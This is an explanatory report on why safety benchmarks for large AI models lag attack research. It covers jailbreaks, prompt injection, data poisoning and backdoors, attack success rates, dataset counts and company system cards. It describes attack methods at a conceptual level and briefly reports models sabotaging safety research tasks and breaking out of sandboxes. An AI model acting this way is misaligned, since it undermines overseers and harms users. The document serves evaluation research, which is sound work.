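# Why safety evaluation of large AI models lags behind attack research, and what a standard benchmark suite would need

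## What attacks, defences and safety benchmarks are

Large AI models learn from vast amounts of data, and people use them for many tasks, such as conversation, programming, making pictures and operating other software. Developers train many of these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. An attack is an input or manipulation meant to make a model behave in a way its developer or user does not want. A defence is anything a developer changes in the model or builds around it to prevent that behaviour. A safety benchmark is a fixed procedure, with test cases and a scoring rule, for comparing how safely models behave.

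Attack research and benchmark research depend on each other, because a benchmark for resistance to attack has to include attacks, and researchers who propose a new attack need a test to show that it works.

### The models

*Safety at Scale* (Ma et al., 2025) reviews 574 technical papers on the safety of large models. The models in those papers fall roughly into five types. Image recognisers label a picture or outline the objects in it. Language models, such as chatbots, take in text and write text. Vision-language models also accept pictures, so a user can photograph a form and ask what it means. Image generators turn a written description into a picture. They are commonly "diffusion models", which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Agents are large models that act over several steps, using tools such as a browser, a code runner or email.

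How a tester can score a model depends largely on the type of model. For an image recogniser, a computer can check the label against the correct one. Free text is harder to score because a person or a program has to judge whether the answer is harmful. For an agent, the text may matter little, and the tester checks what the agent did, such as whether it sent an email or deleted a file.

### The attacks

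*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a widely used vocabulary for attacks. It sorts them partly by when the attacker acts, during training or after release, and partly by the attacker's goal: disrupting the service, making the model perform wrongly, obtaining private information, or getting around restrictions on misuse.

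Most of the attacks in the chapters that follow happen after release. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the model misread it; researchers have made vision systems take stop signs for speed limit signs this way. In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page, take over its behaviour. The user of a jailbroken model is the attacker, whereas the user of an injected one is usually the victim. (Vassilev and colleagues call this second case "indirect" prompt injection, and use the shorter name for a wider class that includes text the user types.)

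In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters examples in the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. One possible result is a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a square of white pixels in the corner of an image, and then does what the attacker chose.

Extraction attacks recover information that was supposed to stay hidden, such as passages of the training data, details of the model's design, or the instructions an application's designer gave it. Energy-latency attacks waste computation. In one attack in the survey by Ma and colleagues, a patch that can be added to any image makes an image recogniser use more time and energy without changing its accuracy. A benchmark that recorded only accuracy would not detect this attack.

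How well an attack works can also depend heavily on what the attacker knows. "White-box" attackers have full knowledge of the model, including its design and training data. "Black-box" attackers have little or none and may only be able to send queries and read the answers. Black-box conditions are closer to what an ordinary outsider faces, while Vassilev and colleagues explain that white-box attacks are of interest because they test a system against the worst case. A success rate should therefore be reported together with the kind of attacker that produced it.

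### The defences

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024), a benchmark of attacks and refusals, divides defences for language models into model-level and system-level defences. Model-level defences change how the model responds, mostly through further training that teaches it to refuse. System-level defences leave the model unchanged and add something around it, such as a filter that checks the user's request or the model's answer. Filters were the most common defence in commercial products at the time. But a jailbroken model can help the user get past a filter by writing its answer in a code the filter does not recognise, which is an argument for using both kinds of defence.

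Developers defend image recognisers in similar ways. They can train the model on perturbed images, redesign its internals to be less sensitive to them, try to detect tampered inputs, or clean each input before the model processes it. Training on perturbed images has the best reputation but is expensive.

Safety test results depend on which layers of defence are switched on. Testing a downloaded model without filters measures something different from testing the finished product with its filters, so neither score can substitute for the other.

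None of these defences has the sort of guarantee that some encryption has. Vassilev and colleagues note that no one has information-theoretic security proofs for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and that developers adopt many defences because they appear to work in practice. The case for such a defence depends on tests, so it is weak or out of date if the tests are. This is the main reason benchmarks deserve so much attention.

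### Datasets, benchmarks and red-teaming

A dataset is only a collection, such as a file of harmful requests. Raji and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, describe a benchmark as one or more datasets together with a metric, taken to represent some task or ability, which a community of researchers adopts as a shared way to compare methods. The metric reduces performance to a single number. The community matters because anyone can publish a file and a scoring script, but these become a shared standard only after other people use them. A later definition, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), is similar and explicitly allows tests in which people interact with the model.

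The HarmBench dataset, for example, consists of 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving an image. Mazeika and colleagues turned it into a benchmark by fixing the rest of the procedure: how attacks produce test cases, how much text the model generates in reply (512 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write), and how a classifier decides whether the behaviour occurred. They also reserved 410 of the behaviours for the final test and barred researchers from tuning attacks or defences on them.

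A benchmark suite is a set of benchmarks that testers run and report together under one protocol. A leaderboard is a published ranking of models by their scores. It adds no new evidence, and any flaw in the underlying test carries over to the ranking. Terminology varies. In its guidance *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine governments and the European Union, uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks and "testing run" for several together. It notes that others call the single set a "benchmark".

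Red-teaming is a structured search for flaws, often by adversarial methods. A red team can follow a hunch, drop it, and try something nobody had listed in advance, which a benchmark by design cannot do. However, red-teaming results are harder to compare, because two teams with different skills and amounts of time will find different things. The distinction between red-teaming and benchmarking has become less clear. Red teams traditionally described weaknesses, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that people increasingly use red-teaming to produce numbers and compare systems by them.

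Not every safety benchmark involves an attacker, because a model can produce an insult or a false medical claim in answer to an innocent question. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safety tests for language models, lists toxicity, bias and truthfulness alongside robustness to hostile input. Benchmarks are also only one of several evaluation tools. NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), recommends them especially to organisations short of time, expertise or money, and states that they cannot meet every objective.

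### Capability, propensity and safeguards

If the worry is that a language model will help people break into computers, there are at least three things to test. A test of dangerous capability checks whether the model can find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software at all. A test of propensity checks whether the model, when asked to repair a program as an agent, breaks into a neighbouring server without being told to. A test of safeguards checks whether the model still refuses when a user asks outright for an attack and uses a jailbreak. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines safeguards as technical interventions by developers to prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions.

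A refusal is the result the developer wants in a safeguard test, but in a capability test it leaves the model's ability unmeasured. The International Network therefore describes evaluators rewording prompts to reduce refusals when they want to measure the upper limit of a model's ability, and asks them to record whether safeguards were on or off. A model that fails to produce a working exploit might lack the ability or might be refusing, and a tester who does not know which has learned little. Weak safeguards may be harmless on an incapable model today but would be a problem on its more capable successor.

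Propensity is the hardest of these to pin down. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, put the contrast informally: capability is what a system can do, propensity what it tends to do. The mathematics differs as well. Standard models of capability assume that more is better: as a system's ability rises past a question's difficulty, its chance of success goes up and stays up. With a tendency such as caution, a system can have too little or too much. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore give each test item a lower and an upper bound, $[b_l, b_u]$, and expect a system to do well when its own level $\theta$ lies between them:

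$$b_l \le \theta \le b_u.$$

Researchers built tests for four tendencies, including risk aversion and the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge, and used prompts to steer language models to different levels of each. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in tendency led to predictable differences in performance. This is decent evidence of a real distinction between capability and tendency. It does not establish how a model will behave without such prompts, which safety testers usually want to know.

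### One score, from start to finish

Most figures in jailbreak research are attack success rates, so the example below works through one. Its numbers are invented, though HarmBench does have a category of 200 plain-text "standard" behaviours.

A tester starts with 200 harmful requests and one attack. The attack rewrites each request, for example by adding text to it, which gives 200 altered prompts. The tester sends each prompt to the model once and saves the response. Then a judge, which may be a person, a simple rule or another model, reads each response beside the original request and marks it 1 if it counts as unsafe and 0 if it does not. Write $p_i$ for the original request, $r_i$ for the response and $J$ for the judge's mark. The attack success rate (ASR) over $N$ requests is

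$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(r_i, p_i).$$

If the judge marks 14 responses as unsafe, the rate is 14/200, or 7%. Mazeika and colleagues define the rate separately for each behaviour, averaging over all the test cases meant to elicit it. With one test case per behaviour, averaging their rates over the 200 behaviours also gives 7%.

The tester has learned that this judge counted 14 of these 200 responses as unsafe when this attack was used on this model under these settings. Chouldechova and colleagues call that a descriptive statement. People usually want to conclude more, either that the model would respond unsafely to about 7% of similar requests (an inferential claim) or that it is safer than a model that scored 12% (an evaluative claim). Both claims need support beyond this result.

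If the 200 requests were a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, a standard 95% confidence interval for the whole pool would run from about 4% to about 11%, which is wide enough to make many comparisons unclear. NIST has tested more refined ways to calculate this uncertainty, using results from 22 language models on three general benchmarks. But harmful test requests are seldom drawn at random. Mazeika and colleagues designed theirs by hand, guided by a summary of four AI companies' usage policies. A confidence interval cannot show how well a hand-made list represents what real attackers will ask for.

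Chouldechova and colleagues would have the tester define what the 7% estimates by writing down a threat model with three parts: what counts as a harmful response, which the judge only approximates; what range of requests the attacker might make; and what the attacker knows and can do. Two success rates are comparable only if the quantities they estimate can be meaningfully compared and each test measures its quantity accurately. A stricter judge could turn 14 successes into 9 without any change in the model.

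The figure also does not measure how the model would respond to a different attack, or to an attacker who tries each request fifty times. To find out how much the attack contributed, the tester would first have to send the 200 requests unaltered; if 12 of them had succeeded anyway, the attack would have added very little. A rude limerick and a usable recipe for a poison count equally. A low rate does not show that the model is useful either, since a model that refused every request, harmful or harmless, would score a perfect 0%.

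## Whether evaluation really lags behind attack research

The claim that safety evaluation lags behind attack research can mean at least three things: there are fewer tests than attacks, there are many tests but too few are shared for laboratories to compare results, or the tests omit attacks that researchers already know about. Counts of papers and datasets can largely settle the first two. The third depends on what the tests contain, which the section on coverage discusses.

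### Attacks and defences

The best-known count comes from *Safety at Scale*. The survey team searched by keyword for particular types of model and threat, removed nontechnical papers and those not about safety by hand, and sorted the rest by model type and by kind of attack or defence. The first version covered 390 papers and the later one 574. Both versions report that 60% of the research is on attacks and 40% on defences, and both call this a significant gap.

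The survey's own listings support the split given in that passage, although it is a little suspicious that the wording stayed identical between versions after 184 papers were added. The first version's outline lists 232 attack papers and 160 defence papers, so attacks make up 59%. In the later version, the tables for every model type except agents list 243 attacks and 172 defences, which is again 59%.

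The attack share depends on what counts as a defence. Of those 172 entries, 16 concern alignment in general, mostly methods of training a language model on human or AI feedback, and 23 concern intellectual property, such as watermarks for generated pictures. Without these 39, the attack share rises to 65%. Some of the sorting is close to arbitrary. UnSeg and Anti-DreamBooth both add noise to images to stop models learning from them, but UnSeg is listed among the poisoning attacks and Anti-DreamBooth under intellectual property protection.

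The overall figure also hides large differences between model types. The tables list 32 attacks and only 9 defences for vision-language models. For image generators they list 62 attacks and 60 defences, though all 23 intellectual property entries are in this group.

There is no clear reason why the 60 to 40 ratio of attack papers to defence papers should be even. An attack paper only has to demonstrate one way in, and a single good defence can answer many attacks, so a healthy field might well produce more attack papers than defence papers. The ratio also doesn't directly measure the state of evaluation, since a defence is not a test, and a field could have as many defences as attacks without an agreed way to check whether any of the defences worked.

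### How many tests there are

*Safety at Scale* lists tests separately from attacks and defences: 18 datasets and benchmarks for language models, 9 for vision-language models and 27 for agents. These lists cover commonly used resources and were not meant to be exhaustive, so they don't establish that tests are scarce, even next to 243 attacks on the other model types alone. The first version of the survey named only three benchmarks for language-model agents. The ninefold increase probably reflects both many new benchmarks and a more thorough search for them, and the survey gives no way to separate the two.

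In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues counted open text datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models, with a cutoff of 17 December 2024. They included only datasets that could be downloaded from GitHub or Hugging Face, two sites where researchers share code and data, and left out images, audio and code generation. They defined safety broadly to include social bias, toxic language, moral values and hazardous behaviours such as power-seeking, as well as jailbreaks.

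They put a list of 44 datasets online in January 2024 and asked researchers on Twitter and Reddit what was missing, which produced 51 more. Then they followed the references in each dataset's paper, and the references in those, which added another 49. They decided against a keyword search because combinations such as "language model", "safety" and "dataset" returned thousands of results and still missed relevant work whose authors never used the word "safety", such as collections of toxic conversations.

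Of the 144 datasets, nine date from 2020 or earlier, 16 from 2021, 17 from 2022, 43 from 2023 and 59 from 2024. Researchers made 112 of them for evaluation only, and six as collections of good conversations for training. Röttger and colleagues conclude that there is much more work on evaluating the safety of language models than on improving it, which is nearly the reverse of the usual complaint. That conclusion goes a bit far, since plenty of people improve models without publishing a dataset. Still, 59 new datasets in a single year make it hard to call tests scarce.

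These totals somewhat overstate the growth in independent tests, because 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 took some or all of their items from older datasets, compared with 10 of the 43 from 2023. Röttger and colleagues read this reuse as a sign of growing maturity, and they may be right.

A newer count supports the same conclusion. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*. They searched preprints and the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics for titles and abstracts containing "benchmark" and at least one term from a list that included "safety", "bias", "privacy" and "red teaming". They then read the abstracts to confirm that each paper introduced a safety benchmark and was in English.

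The researchers then coded the benchmarks, recording, for example, which risks each one specified and how it scored them. Two coders first labelled the same ten items to settle the definitions. The whole team then divided up the benchmarks and cross-checked one another's labels. They worked in batches and looked for new patterns. After 160 benchmarks, further batches of 10 to 15 added nothing of substance, but the team continued to 210 to make sure.

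The 210 benchmarks are therefore a sample. At least that many safety benchmarks exist, and the true number could be far higher. Subtracting 144 from 210 doesn't give a rate of growth either, because Yu and colleagues did not restrict themselves to text, while Röttger and colleagues included datasets whose makers never called them benchmarks. Yu and colleagues stopped after fifty more benchmarks revealed no new pattern, which suggests that many benchmarks use similar methods, including the reliance on known risks and pass-or-fail scores that later sections take up. They advise readers to treat their exact counts as indicative, which seems right for labels that depend on judgement.

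Searching by threat name favours attack and defence papers, which nearly always name a threat, over general tests of harmful answers, which may not. Yu and colleagues would have missed any test whose title and abstract lacked the word "benchmark". Both search methods make tests look rarer than they are. The approach in *SafetyPrompts* avoids this problem but favours datasets known to people who answer requests on social media or who cite each other, and the reviewers think it likely that they missed some.

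Lists of attacks are incomplete too. Tests almost certainly do not outnumber attacks, even though the language-model tables in *Safety at Scale* contain 95 attacks and *SafetyPrompts* contains 112 evaluation datasets. The audit described in the section on coverage went through 932 attack papers. Only 13 of the 144 datasets were designed to get unsafe answers from models trained to respond safely, while *Safety at Scale* lists 28 jailbreaks of language models from 2024 or earlier. Most of the other datasets contain simpler questions, with no attacker involved.

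Such a tally will also undercount evaluation if it puts each paper under a single heading, because a paper that presents an attack or a defence may also introduce a test. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, comes from the same 2023 paper as GCG, an automated jailbreak that searches for text to add to a request. *Safety at Scale* lists IDEATOR, a method that uses one model to produce attacks on others, among the jailbreaks and lists the 3,654 attacks it generated among the benchmarks. I2P, a common set of prompts for checking whether image generators produce inappropriate pictures, first appeared in a defence paper about a way of steering generators towards safe output.

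The literal claim that there are fewer tests than attacks is probably true, but it is a weak criticism because researchers can reuse a test. If they ran a thousand jailbreaks on one benchmark, they could compare all the results. They could not do this if every attack paper introduced its own test, even though the number of tests would then match the number of attacks.

The totals also leave out timing, which is what "lag" usually suggests. Evaluation came later than attacks for backdoors in language models, but not for automated jailbreaks. *Safety at Scale* lists eight backdoor attacks on language models from the two years before BackdoorLLM (2024), which it describes as the first benchmark for backdoor attacks on text generation. The GCG jailbreak attack and the AdvBench benchmark, however, were published together. A benchmark published with an attack is a weaker test because the people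 who chose its questions also wanted the attack to succeed.

### How few tests people share

The evidence for the second claim is much stronger. Röttger and colleagues recorded which open safety datasets nine popular benchmark suites used. Together the suites used 26 datasets, 17 of which appeared in only one suite. The most widely shared was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common human falsehoods. It appeared in four suites. Five other datasets appeared in three suites each. On average, each of the 26 datasets appeared in 1.6 suites.

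Some of this divergence is reasonable. Six of the nine are general-purpose suites that cover safety as one topic among many, and a suite that checks for social bias does not need the same questions as one that checks for knowledge of chemical weapons. But the suites devoted to safety also diverge. Five of the 11 open safety datasets in one of them, TrustLLM, appear in none of the other eight suites. Developers who publish safety results for new models also differ in the datasets they use. Across 29 model releases, they used only 14 open datasets in total, and six of those were used only once.

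The tables in *Safety at Scale* list the data used for each entry, so they show which data attack researchers tend to choose. The table below counts these entries for four kinds of attack.

| Kind of attack | Attacks listed | Most common test data | Attacks that use it | Attacks with custom data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images, against image recognisers | 16 | ImageNet | 16 | 0 |
| Jailbreaks of language models | 30 | AdvBench | 15 | 7 |
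| Jailbreaks of image generators | 14 | I2P | 4 | 6 |
| Prompt injection against agents | 9 | None in common | – | 7 |

(The first row covers attacks on vision transformers, a common design for image recognisers. One of the jailbreaks of image generators used both I2P and custom data.)

All 16 attacks on image recognisers used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Half of the language-model jailbreaks used AdvBench. For image generators, more researchers built their own data than used any single existing dataset, and the prompt injection entries have no dataset in common. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the numbers are small, the survey is selective, and the image-generation dataset I2P is newer than the source materials of several alternatives. Still, it is plausible that researchers share datasets less when attacking agents than when attacking image recognisers.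 Image labels are easy to score, while somebody has to decide what counts as a successful attack on an agent, and each team seems to have decided for itself.

The row for language models shows that half the field uses AdvBench, but this dataset is only a shared list of requests. The survey's tables do not record which judge each team used or how many attempts it allowed per request, so two jailbreaks with success rates of 80% on AdvBench may have been tested quite differently. None of the 30 jailbreak entries lists HarmBench, which does fix the procedure, although 20 of them date from 2024, the year HarmBench came out, or from 2025. This is not evidence that anyone rejected HarmBench, because some of those 20 projects must have been well under way when it came out. Two of the 30 used requests from JailbreakBench, another attempt at a common standard for jailbreaks.

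The counts support the complaint that researchers don't agree on which safety tests to use. Researchers have built many tests, with the number produced each year rising from 2021 to 2024, but they mostly use different ones. For someone reading a safety score, this matters more than the ratio of attacks to tests or of attacks to defences. If two rival developers report good results on different respectable open datasets, a customer can't tell from those results which model is safer.

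The objections that weaken the other counts matter less here. A biased keyword search cannot change which datasets the nine named suites contain, and whether a dataset first appeared in an attack paper does not affect how much the suites overlap. The age of the data is a greater worry, because the list of model releases dates from July 2024 and the review of suites from the same year. A newer count might find more overlap, but the increase would have to be large, since the 59 datasets that appeared in 2024 alone are more than twice as many as all nine suites had adopted.

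## Why researchers produce more attacks than shared tests

At least five explanations are plausible, and all of them could be true at once:

1. An attack needs to succeed only once, while a claim of safety has to hold over a great many inputs.
2. A new attack makes a paper, while maintaining a test earns little credit.
3. Outsiders lack access to important models and to the safeguards around them.
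4. People disagree about what counts as harm.
5. Companies test their models in private and do not share the tests.

The counts in the previous section suggest that researchers build many tests but seldom use the same ones. The reasons attacking is easier than defending don't necessarily explain this.

### One success is enough for an attacker

The first explanation is mostly arithmetic. Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak works with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ attempts works is

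$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$ = 1%, an attacker has a 14% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. The tester has a harder job. If all $n$ of a tester's attempts fail, the 95% upper limit on $p$ is about $3/n$, so ruling out a success rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts with no successes. The result covers only attacks like the ones the tester tried.

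Repeated attempts matter in practice, even though real attempts are not independent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the developer's report on the new model's tests and safeguards, includes a jailbreak test that the model passes only if it resists all $n$ attempts. The card also covers a prompt injection test by Gray Swan, a company that develops automated attacks and evaluations, using 1,810 selected attacks. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for an earlier model. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 8.5% would correspond to only about 0.6% per attempt.

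Failed attacks support much weaker conclusions than successful ones, because a single jailbreak is enough to show that a model's safeguards can be broken. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a contractor, Trajectory Labs, that spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get working exploits for known software flaws. It never got one from Fable 5.1 alone, though it succeeded in four sessions with help from a second, less capable model. Anthropic reported that its testing had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but added that it did not expect its filters to be perfectly robust.

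The premise is true, and it largely explains why attack papers outnumber convincing defences. It explains much less of the shortage of shared tests, because a benchmark only has to run the same attacks on every model in the same way, without proving that any model is safe.

### Credit for building and credit for maintaining

A little direct evidence supports the incentive explanation. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, four then working in industry and one in academia, for about an hour each between November 2025 and January 2026.

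Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. Participants mostly blamed weak incentives and the time and money involved. One had meant to keep improving his benchmark. He put it on Hugging Face, presented it at a conference and talked to people, but never found out whether model developers were using it, so he had little reason to continue. Another needed new data about mental health, which was hard to get.

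Five interviews can show that this happens but not how often. Even if the five had been chosen at random from all benchmark developers, "four out of five" would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Li and colleagues recruited mainly through their own professional networks and social media, so the sample was not random. They also warn that interviewees may want to appear competent, but that bias probably matters less here because admitting to neglect does not make someone look competent.

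A bigger problem is that none of the participants had jailbreaks or prompt injection as a listed focus. Their subjects included mental health, bias, toxicity and human well-being. The interviews therefore provide no evidence about the first half of the premise, that attack research is well rewarded. That may well be true, but it is based mostly on impressions.

Publication records suggest that the shortage is of widely used tests rather than new ones. Röttger and colleagues found that more than three-quarters of the 144 open safety datasets they reviewed had appeared at a conference or in a journal, so researchers can publish new tests as well as new attacks. Of the 156 institutions behind the datasets, 101 had contributed to just one. Maintaining a test beyond its first year, or running someone else's, seems to bring researchers little credit. If the rewards go to novelty, one would expect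 many new attacks and many new tests, with most tests used by few people besides their makers, which is close to what the counts show.

### Access to models and their safeguards

Some companies now release the same model in more than one version. Anthropic makes Claude Fable generally available but gives only vetted organisations direct access to Claude Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when the public version blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model answers instead. An outside tester may therefore be scoring answers from two models.

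Independent testers ran into this problem with the earlier Claude Fable 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the model had a composite pass rate of 22.0% in one test, but only 17.6% on the tasks where its safeguards had diverted responses to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Switching the safeguards off would not have solved the problem, because the score would then describe a model the public can't use. With the safeguards on, a score can become outdated at any time, because Anthropic can adjust them. The company does adjust them, and in early testing it recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1.

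Outsiders sometimes have no access to a model at all. Google is initially offering Gemini 4 Carbon only to a limited group of cyber defenders, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026). Anthropic had shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user because of a US export control order by the time the Norwegian research institute Simula published its review of Anthropic's documentation, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

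Still, testers can do a lot with ordinary access. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. When the attacker could adapt over several turns of conversation, attack success rates ranged from 7.89% to 88.30%. Customers would want this sort of comparison between companies, and the testers did not work for any of the five developers.

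Limited access may hold back testers more than attackers. An attacker only has to show that the product gave a dangerous answer, while a tester may need to know whether the model or the filter around it failed. Without this difference, limited access couldn't easily explain why attacks are ahead, because it should hold back attack research too.

Limited access to models doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to comparing safety results. Anyone can run models with downloadable weights without the developer's filters, yet *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes their safety documentation as fragmented and non-comparable. It finds that the content of this documentation depends more on who the developer is than on a model's popularity or technical characteristics. Better access would help researchers test restricted models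 and their safeguards, but it probably wouldn't be enough to get the field to agree on a test.

### Disagreement about harm

Someone who builds a safety test has to decide what counts as a failure. One developer interviewed by Li and colleagues asked mental health experts to label data for his benchmark, and found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful. He organised training sessions with long group discussions, followed by several rounds of labelling.

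The participants disagreed about what low agreement between raters means. One saw it as a defect to fix, because a test whose raters can't agree can't be valid. Another thought it often reflects real differences, since people in different parts of the world recognise different stereotypes, and that a good benchmark should cover the whole range of views. Developers who take the first view will discuss disputed cases until the raters agree, or drop them, while those who take the second will keep them. Dropping them seems to be common. In the review of 210 benchmarks by Yu and colleagues, 94% disclosed uncertainty about their labels, and many handled it by setting a minimum level of agreement and excluding borderline cases.

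Companies use their own rules to decide which responses are safe. OpenAI counts a response as safe if OpenAI's policies do not disallow it, and Anthropic tests against its own usage policy. The choice of rule can affect whether a new model looks better or worse than the last. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to each conversation), Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests, compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs. In one scenario, Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose but then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged many responses for this kind of practical detail even when they discouraged drug use, though a public health worker might well have judged some of them harmless.

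An attack researcher can avoid most arguments about what counts as harmful by choosing requests that nobody would defend. Someone building a general test can't do this as easily, which makes disagreement about harm one of the better explanations for why researchers produce more attacks than shared tests.

It also suggests that shared tests should appear first where people disagree least about harm, and there is some sign of this. Hardly anyone thinks an agent should follow instructions on a web page to send its user's money to a stranger. This kind of attack, called prompt injection, is also one of the few areas where OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all report results from an outside benchmark, apparently the same one from Gray Swan. But the prompt injection papers counted in the previous section had no dataset in common, so agreement about harm is not enough to produce shared tests.

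Even the companies' figures are difficult to compare. OpenAI's 8.5% is the estimated chance of a success within 15 attempts. Help Net Security reports Google's figures as 0.7% for Gemini 4 Argon and zero for Carbon, but does not give the number of attempts. Comparing 0.7% with 8.5% might therefore mean comparing one attempt with fifteen.

### What developers test and report

Companies seem to have little use for public benchmarks. Industry participants interviewed by Li and colleagues said they did not use published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations, relying instead on internal systems that drew on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback. One participant suspected that companies often publish safety benchmarks for public relations, and another worried that good scores would give developers a false sense of safety.

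Röttger and colleagues reviewed what companies had published about the 29 model releases behind the July 2024 top 50 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. For 13 of the 29, including GPT-4o, the strongest model on the list, the release documents contained no quantitative safety results. Of the 16 releases with results, 11 relied at least partly on undisclosed data, and three of those (Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Phi 3) relied on it entirely.

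The few open datasets that developers used tended to be old. The five most popular all dated from 2020 or 2022, although most datasets in the review were newer. TruthfulQA appeared in eight releases and BBQ, a test of social bias, in six. Two of the five, RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, test how a model completes a fragment of text, which is not how people use a chatbot.

By 2026 the leading companies were publishing far more. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, and Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon runs to 217. But the main tests are still private. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house, including one that used harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. OpenAI built its main test of harmful requests from difficult conversations with its users, after its older tests became too easy for recent models.

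The companies also change these tests between releases. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare its latest scores with those in earlier system cards, and Anthropic notes that routine updates have shifted its results for older models. Both rerun some older models on the current tests, so a reader can follow one company's progress within a single card. Following it across several cards is much harder, and comparing two companies is harder still.

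Anthropic and OpenAI still report results from some public tests. Anthropic's card includes BBQ, MASK (a test of honesty), and SHADE-Arena, which it uses to study whether a model could evade safeguards. Both companies report HealthBench, a public test of answers to health questions. The industry participants' account is therefore too strong for at least two of the largest developers, although public tests make up a small part of their safety reporting.

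Long reports can also be hard to interpret. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's documents for Argon, the blogger thezvi complained that readers had no way to judge what many of the scores meant. For red-teaming, Google's model card stated only that the results "satisfied required launch thresholds". Thezvi also accused Google of comparing Argon with different older models on different measures, so that Argon always came out ahead.

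Outside the largest language-model companies, documentation is often thinner. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards, which are usually shorter than system cards. Technical categories appeared in more than 90% of them, but safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), which concerns child sexual abuse material, includes an audit of 14 widely used image and video generators. Several, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, had no public card. Among those with cards, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections dedicated to child safety. The audit covered only documents, so developers may have safeguards they haven't described.

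### Whether private tests are better

Developers have good reasons to keep a test private. Public prompts can end up in a model's training data. One of the benchmark developers in the interviews said that a prompt is valid only until you share it, and he gave each dataset he published an estimated expiry date. Companies also have material that outsiders lack. OpenAI, for example, can draw on conversations in which its models performed badly, but it could hardly publish many of them without exposing its users.

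Private tests can also be more demanding than the public ones they replace. In a paper covered by Business Standard in November 2026, Anthropic criticised tests that use single prompts and count refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide may score well on such a test while failing people who need help. Anthropic recommends simulated conversations in which a second model plays the user and replies to the tested model, which fails if it responds inappropriately at any point.

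One of Anthropic's internal security tests lets an attacking model make up to 400 calls to the model under test, see when a safeguard blocks it, and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. An automatic check then determines whether the attack achieved its goal. Before testing Fable 5.1, Anthropic removed two tasks, added seven, improved the grader and reran the test on three older models. Four of the five interviewed developers had done much less to maintain their public benchmarks.

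So a private test may well be better for finding and fixing weaknesses before release, but its results are much less useful to anyone outside the company. Simula compared Anthropic's system cards with those of OpenAI and Google and found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on internal testing software, others on very large amounts of computing power or on settings that Anthropic did not offer to customers. The reviewers found similar practices at the other companies, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors about how its models compared with others and about test data leaking into training.

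The same review shows why outside checks matter even when a company publishes bad news. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 included the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the model was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The reviewers objected that Anthropic had placed this and other declines under a reassuring headline. With a shared test, readers could have judged how bad the result was by comparing it with a rival model's.

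Companies also make mistakes. OpenAI corrected its HealthBench scores for GPT-6 Astra 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the test. Outsiders can at least try to repeat that measurement because HealthBench is public, but they can't do so with a test built from private conversations.

The main argument for private testing is that it keeps the questions secret, but that doesn't require each company to have its own questions. Examination boards keep their papers secret and still give every candidate the same one. A third party could hold the prompts and run them on every company's models, and some outside evaluators already work inside laboratories. This would let customers compare models while the questions stayed secret, though it would not replace tests based on a company's own user data.

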